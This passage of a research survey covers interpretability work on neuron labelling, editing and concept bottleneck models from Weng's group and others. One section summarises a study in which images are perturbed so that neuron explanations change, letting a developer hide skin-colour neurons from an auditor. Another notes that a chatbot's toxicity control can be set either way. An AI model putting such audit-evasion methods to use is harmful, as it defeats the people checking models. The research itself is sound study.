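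Of 18 metrics, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. Most failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, doubling its labels changes plain accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, even though half the labels are now wrong. Mixing a neuron's top inputs with random ones, a sampling method common in work on language models, made even correlation fail the extra-labels test.

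This result weakens some of the group's own evidence. Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's most activating images measures recall. Both studies of CLIP-Dissect's hidden-neuron labels did this, and so did the study in which Describe-and-Dissect came out ahead. People in such a study would probably accept the label "animal" even if the neuron responded only to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that WPMI, the basis of CLIP-Dissect's matching score, passes with some settings but not others. The 95% result for output neurons is unaffected because it comes from comparing labels with known class names.

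Passing is a minimum requirement. In a further comparison on neurons with known roles, correlation was best at ranking correct explanations above wrong ones.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Using human judges to measure correlation is expensive, because they have to check for the concept in images from the neuron's whole range of activations. Labelling an entire image set for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 72 cents with two statistical techniques.

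The first is importance sampling. Most images neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, so a small random sample may not contain the concept at all. The researchers use SigLIP and the neuron's activation to favour images that are likely to matter most to the correlation, then reweight the answers to correct for the uneven selection. This cut the number of images about 30-fold. The second technique accounts for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. It treats each answer as uncertain evidence and combines it with a prior estimate from SigLIP. This cut the number of ratings by another factor of five. The full study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

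It compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet networks, with one description per neuron. Linear Explanations, limited to a single concept, had the highest average correlation at 0.195. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.160, and Describe-and-Dissect came last with 0.120, just behind two methods from other groups. This reverses the earlier ranking of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. The researchers suspect that descriptions based only on the images that activate a neuron most strongly are too specific to fit its weaker responses, and that methods built on language models are less consistent.

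The reversal is less clear than it looks from the averages. On ResNet-50, the two methods were about level, and Describe-and-Dissect was slightly ahead when the analysis didn't use SigLIP's estimates as a prior. Most of the gap came from the other network, a vision transformer. Linear Explanations has a more consistent lead, since it came first on both networks with or without that prior. Still, a correlation of about 0.2 is low, even allowing for noisy ratings.

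### How easily the labels change

Altering the images used to produce an explanation can also change the explanation. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes a hypothetical auditor who looks for neurons that respond to skin colour but must rely on test images from the developer. A developer who wanted to hide such neurons could tamper with the images without changing the network.

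They tested Network Dissection and MILAN. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed the labels of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers. The researchers also adjusted pixels deliberately to lower a neuron's activation where its current concept appears and raise it where a chosen false concept appears, with a cap on the change to any pixel. Altering fewer than 10% of the images this way changed the labels of more than 80% of neurons. In one example, a neuron's label went from "buses" to "beds". The study didn't include CLIP-Dissect, so its results don't show how robust that method is to such changes.

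Even with honest images, a label may depend on which ones the researchers happened to pick. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrowed a tool from learning theory to limit this error. Training searches for a network that matches a given concept, while neuron labelling searches for a concept that matches a given neuron, so similar guarantees apply. If the images are a random sample, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen concept's true similarity to the neuron is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. When the measure is accuracy,

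r = √(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n the number of images. With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, 2r is about 0.02. For IoU, however, n counts only the images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. If there are 500 of these, 2r grows to about 0.23, which is a very loose guarantee for a score between 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't protect the auditor, because tampered images are no longer a random sample. And the best concept on the list may still be a poor description.

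The same paper offers a practical way to check whether a neuron's label is stable. It draws 100 new image sets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and labels the neuron each time. The user gets the smallest set of concepts that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs, instead of a single label. The method can also guarantee that this set contains the right concept with a certain probability, but only if that concept is on the list of candidates and scores higher than every other by a clear margin. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues think Network Dissection may be steadier because it uses the location of the activation.

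### Editing language models

Researchers can also test their account of a component by changing the component and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Weng's group has done this with language models, where the component doesn't need a label in words.

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) studied three small models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the output of DeepSeek's R1. The models sometimes reasoned very briefly and got the answer wrong, even on easy problems. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 school maths problems and averaged the model's internal state separately over answers with more than 1,000 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning and those with fewer than 100. The difference between the two averages gave a direction along which they could shift the state. Shifting it one way made the reasoning longer, and shifting it the other way made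 the reasoning shorter and less accurate.

They then looked for the attention heads, the components that carry information between words, whose output pointed most strongly in the "short" direction. They picked the top 2%, mostly in the middle layers, and edited each head's output weights W:

W ← W(I − vvᵀ)

Here v is the short-reasoning direction, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The edit removes the part of the head's output that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. It changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters and needs no retraining.

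Accuracy rose by 5.44 percentage points on the answers with the shortest reasoning and by 2.43 points overall, averaged over three models and five maths tests. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 82.3% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while gains on the hardest problems were below one point and the smallest model got slightly worse. The smallest model gained 17.7 points on a multiple-choice test, partly because the edit made it follow the answer format more often. Without that result, the overall average gain is about 1.3 points. The average length of the models' reasoning fell by 0.5%, so the gains didn't come simply from longer reasoning on every problem.

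Skill unlearning tries to remove one ability, such as writing code or solving elementary maths problems, and keep the others. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) presents two methods that need no training. While the model runs, Neuron Adjust shifts the values entering individual neurons towards those typical of the skills to keep. Key Space Detection blocks any internal query that falls inside the box-shaped region of the model's "key space" where the target skill's queries cluster. In tests on maths, code and language skills, this removed the target skill almost completely with a negligible loss of overall ability. But blocking a skill doesn't erase it from the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the block could presumably get the skill back.

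## Can a network be built so that its reasons are readable?

Descriptions of neurons in ordinary networks leave out most of what those neurons do. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this problem because its designers choose the concepts first and train one neuron to score each. The final layer computes every class's score as a weighted sum of those concept scores. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the method in 2020, and their version used human labels for every concept.

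### The case for building it in

Weng and her co-authors make their case for CBMs in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc methods, estimate which parts of an input mattered by fitting a simple approximation to the network's behaviour near that input. The approximation can be wrong, so these methods may pick out the wrong parts. In a CBM, each concept's contribution is its score times its weight, and the contributions plus a constant exactly equal the class's score. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the score.

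The explanation is exact only for this last step. According to the paper, the network below the concept layer is still mostly a black box. If the "red head" neuron actually responds to something else, the sum is still correct but the explanation is misleading.

Weng also accepts post-hoc work. In her 2025 interview with UC San Diego Today, she said her lab wants AI systems to be interpretable and, when one isn't, wants to know "how we can make it more explainable". Her first CBM relied on a post-hoc tool, CLIP-Dissect, for its training objective.

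Weng is the sole lead investigator of her National Science Foundation project, according to UC San Diego Today. The grant supported two of the models described below, VLG-CBM and CB-LLM. Their main results are about interpretability, not robustness guarantees, though the project's title includes both.

### Label-free CBM in four steps

Label-free CBM does not need human concept labels. In the first step, GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of one another or apparently absent from the training images. For CIFAR-10, GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts, and 142 remained after all the filters, including one applied after the third step. Without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars",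 "car" and "a car", which don't explain why an image was classified as an automobile.

In the second step, CLIP scores every training image against every concept. The researchers also run the same images through the backbone, an existing network that stays fixed, and record its features.

The third step trains the concept layer, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Training adjusts the weights so that the neuron's activations match CLIP's scores for its concept, as measured by

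sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Here q lists the neuron's activations over all images and p lists CLIP's scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing each entry gives strong responses more influence: an activation three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while an activation one standard deviation above stays 1. Unlike SoftWPMI, CLIP-Dissect's preferred measure, this one is differentiable, so a network can learn from it directly. The last filter removes any neuron whose similarity to its concept is below 0.45 on images held out for validation.

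The fourth step trains the final layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

The ImageNet model classified 71.95% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard network. A standard network with an equally sparse final layer scored 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for a little under half of the drop in accuracy. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the CBM scored 74.31% and the standard network 76.70%.

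Readable weights also let people correct a model by hand. The ImageNet model had mistaken a hamper for a shopping basket, so the researchers strengthened the link between "made of rope or string" and "hamper" and weakened the link to "shopping basket". Five such edits changed ten weights, corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct predictions wrong. The researchers used the same validation images to select helpful edits and to measure the gain, so the benefit on new images may be smaller.

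Crowd workers rated how well each neuron's concept fitted the ten images that most activated the neuron. They gave an average of 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for the backbone's own neurons with CLIP-Dissect labels. But the group's later work showed that this kind of test can't detect a name that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using the method on medical datasets that have labelled concepts, because CLIP may lack the specialist knowledge.

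### Why random concepts can work

The accuracy figures don't show that the concepts capture what matters about each class, as Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM*. Concept scores can carry information that helps the classifier but has nothing to do with the concepts' names, a problem called information leakage.

Suppose a backbone outputs two features, z₁ and z₂, and two concept neurons mix them with arbitrary weights:

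s₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and s₂ = 3z₁ − z₂

Someone names these neurons "has a flat beak" and "has webbed feet". The final layer can undo the mixing, because z₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and z₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7. It can therefore reproduce any weighted sum of the original features, so the model is as accurate as one without a bottleneck, even though the names are arbitrary.

The theorem extends this to a backbone with d features and k concept neurons with random weights. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original features, the best classifier on the concept scores has an expected squared error of at most

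λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. The group's own ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts and a backbone with 2,048 features. Random concepts in that number would have preserved everything a linear classifier could use.

To limit this, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which also makes each explanation short enough to read. In *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand*, Bruch quotes Weng that limiting this number can "force the model to reason more like a human".

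The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, including a version whose concept layer has random weights.

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |

In the first row, the group's earlier model does 15 points worse than random concepts. The row also shows that an NEC of 5 doesn't stop leakage, since a model using meaningless concepts still identifies more than two thirds of the birds. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the CUB species apart, so even a few random mixtures of its features are still informative. VLG-CBM beats random concepts by 7 points with this backbone and by 35 with CLIP. Readers can therefore learn little about its concepts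 from its accuracy without the random score for comparison.

### Labels that point to something in the picture

VLG-CBM, the group's second image model, also gets its concept labels from a different source, Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. Label-free CBM had used CLIP, which compares a text with the whole picture, and had ended up with concepts such as "loud music" that no picture can show. For each training image, Grounding DINO looks for the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. A concept is labelled "yes" for an image if it gets a box with confidence above 0.15, and a concept that never gets a box is dropped. The concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

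The researchers checked the detector against CUB's human annotations. It found about 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. Another weakness is that the procedure labels a visible yellow beak "no" if the language model didn't list "yellow beak" for that bird's species. The concept labels therefore contain some information about the class itself, which NEC doesn't measure.

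In a pruning test on CUB, the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's decisions and 49.21% of Label-free CBM's. The second result is strong evidence against explaining an unrestricted CBM by listing its top five concepts, because the remaining concepts often decide the outcome. The test doesn't compare the two models fairly, however, because VLG-CBM already had an NEC of 5, which left almost nothing to prune, while Label-free CBM had no such limit.

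Other comparisons measure the quality of the explanations more directly. On CUB, the absence of a concept made up only 0.56% of VLG-CBM's top-five reasons, compared with 23.10% of Label-free CBM's. When the researchers also set the older models to an NEC of 5, some of the models' explanations still included things that weren't in the picture, so a short list alone doesn't ensure an accurate explanation. Crowd workers only slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to Label-free CBM's, giving an average score of 3.33 on a scale where 3 is a tie.

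### Text classification and generation

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text. Its classifier, CB-LLM, starts with concepts that ChatGPT suggests for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, scores how closely each training text matches each concept. A correction step then sets a score to zero if it is negative or the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce these scores, and a sparse final layer chooses the class.

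CB-LLM came within about half a percentage point of a standard fine-tuned model on two of four datasets and slightly beat it on the other two. On Yelp reviews it scored 98.06%, compared with 97.78% for the standard model. Without the correction step it scored 93.12%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate concept scores. But the correction uses the class label, so a positive review that calls good food "overpriced" gets a zero for that concept. Some of the gain may come from training the concept neurons to predict the label.

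The researchers also switched off the "overpriced" neuron, which changed the network's classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about the price, so the neuron's effect mostly matched its name.

Generating text is harder because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. The generating version of CB-LLM, built on Llama3-8B, therefore adds a layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept layer. The model could then carry all the information it uses in the unnamed layer and bypass the concept layer. To prevent this, the researchers train a small linear classifier to detect the concept from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform across the concepts.

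To steer the model, the researchers set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then checked whether the generated text matched the concept. It matched 76 to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21 to 69% without the adversarial training. They also built a chatbot with neurons for harmful requests and toxic replies. It recognized harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. The same control can make the replies toxic, so the chatbot's safety depends on who sets the neurons.

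Sun and colleagues say steering doesn't compromise the quality of the text, but their figures are mixed. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, was 13.03 on Yelp, about twice the standard model's 6.62, although slightly lower than the standard model's on DBpedia. The concepts in these tests were only the datasets' labels, such as "sport" or "business". A reader can see that the model is writing about sport, but the choice of each word still depends partly on neurons that nobody can read. Training removes from those neurons only the concept information that a linear classifier can detect, so some could remain in a more complicated form.

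### Image generators and continual learning

Concept bottlenecks for image generators have the same problem, because a few named attributes can't specify a whole picture. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues dealt with it in 2024 by placing unnamed neurons beside the concepts. Weng's group has instead added a concept layer to generators that were already trained, so no new generator has to be trained. Users can then change the picture by changing a score such as "smiling".

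In 2024, Sin-Han Yang, Oikarinen and Weng applied concepts to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Such a network tends to forget earlier tasks because training on a new one overwrites weights used for them. If researchers know which concepts an earlier task relies on, they can try to protect the corresponding parts of the network during later training.

### Is there a bottleneck at all?

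NEC limits how many concept scores a class can use, but not what each score contains. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that this is the basic flaw in CBMs. Training rewards a neuron for predicting its concept but never penalizes it for carrying other information. Scores of 0.83 and 0.81 for "yellow beak" may both mean "yes", but the final layer can use the difference to distinguish two species.

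To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues trained CBMs on some of a dataset's attributes and tested how much the concept layer revealed about the others, beyond what the named concepts already implied. On CIFAR-10, they used 64 attributes from Label-free CBM's list. The concept layer removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the remaining attributes, almost as much as the 19.8% for an ordinary network. Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of CBMs, which is that a person can correct a wrong concept. When they corrected many concepts at once, the error sometimes rose, because the corrections also overwrote hidden information that the classifier was using.

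Their remedy adds a penalty when a neuron's value differs from a fixed target set by its concept's label. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, the strongest penalty eliminated the measured leakage, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. The CBM's perfect score had come almost entirely from information outside its named concepts. The remedy had much less effect on CIFAR-10, where leakage fell only to 17.6% and accuracy dropped by about three points.

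These experiments trained the concepts and the final classifier together, which encourages leakage. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM train the concept layer first and then freeze it, so the final classifier can't add extra information to the concept scores. But it can still exploit any that is already there, as classifiers did with the random concepts. The criticism therefore applies to Weng's models too, although Almudévar and colleagues didn't measure how much those models leak.

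Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, object that a concept score can be right for the wrong reason. In one example, when they covered the parts of a bird that several concepts described, some of those concepts' scores went up and the CBM still named the species correctly. They propose a "concept integrity" score, which is high when the internal features supporting a concept form one group and that group serves mainly one concept. On CUB, a standard CBM scored 0.500 and a variant called a concept embedding model scored 0.362, although both predicted about 91% of concepts correctly.

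The bird example is more persuasive than the score. Huang and colleagues report results from single training runs, and they concede that high integrity doesn't prove that a concept rests on the right visual evidence. VLG-CBM's boxes and crops partly address this objection by tying each concept to a place in the picture during training. But the VLG-CBM paper doesn't test the finished model on images with the relevant part covered, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that part.

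There is some evidence that better concept labels also reduce leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) say that VLG-CBM's use of a detector makes its labels much more precise. In their own model for news articles with pictures, the concepts it predicted poorly leaked the most about the answer. This is only a correlation, and they still trained the model with a direct penalty on leakage.

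Other researchers have recently objected to the total number of concepts, which can reach thousands even in a model with an NEC of 5, because each class may use different ones. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with unnamed patterns found inside a network and add them to a small model one at a time, choosing those that best explain where it still disagrees with a black-box model. They name the patterns only at the end. They report needing about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods, few enough for a person to check each name. They also warn that a well-named concept may still track a spurious cue, which neither NEC nor a detector's label can rule out.

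In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead rank concepts by usefulness, so that a person correcting a mistake can start at the top and stop early. They argue that the number of checks can grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts. That holds only if the need to look further down the list falls off quickly. If each level of the list is twice as long as the last, as in their example, the rate they fitted on CUB is too slow, and by their theorem the number of checks would grow almost in proportion to the length of the list.

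These newer results don't show whether any of the models is better than VLG-CBM. AnyBottle's eight datasets include none of the five used for VLG-CBM. Moreau and colleagues' model is designed for images paired with text. Chen and colleagues do use CUB, but they train on its human concept labels, which VLG-CBM doesn't use.
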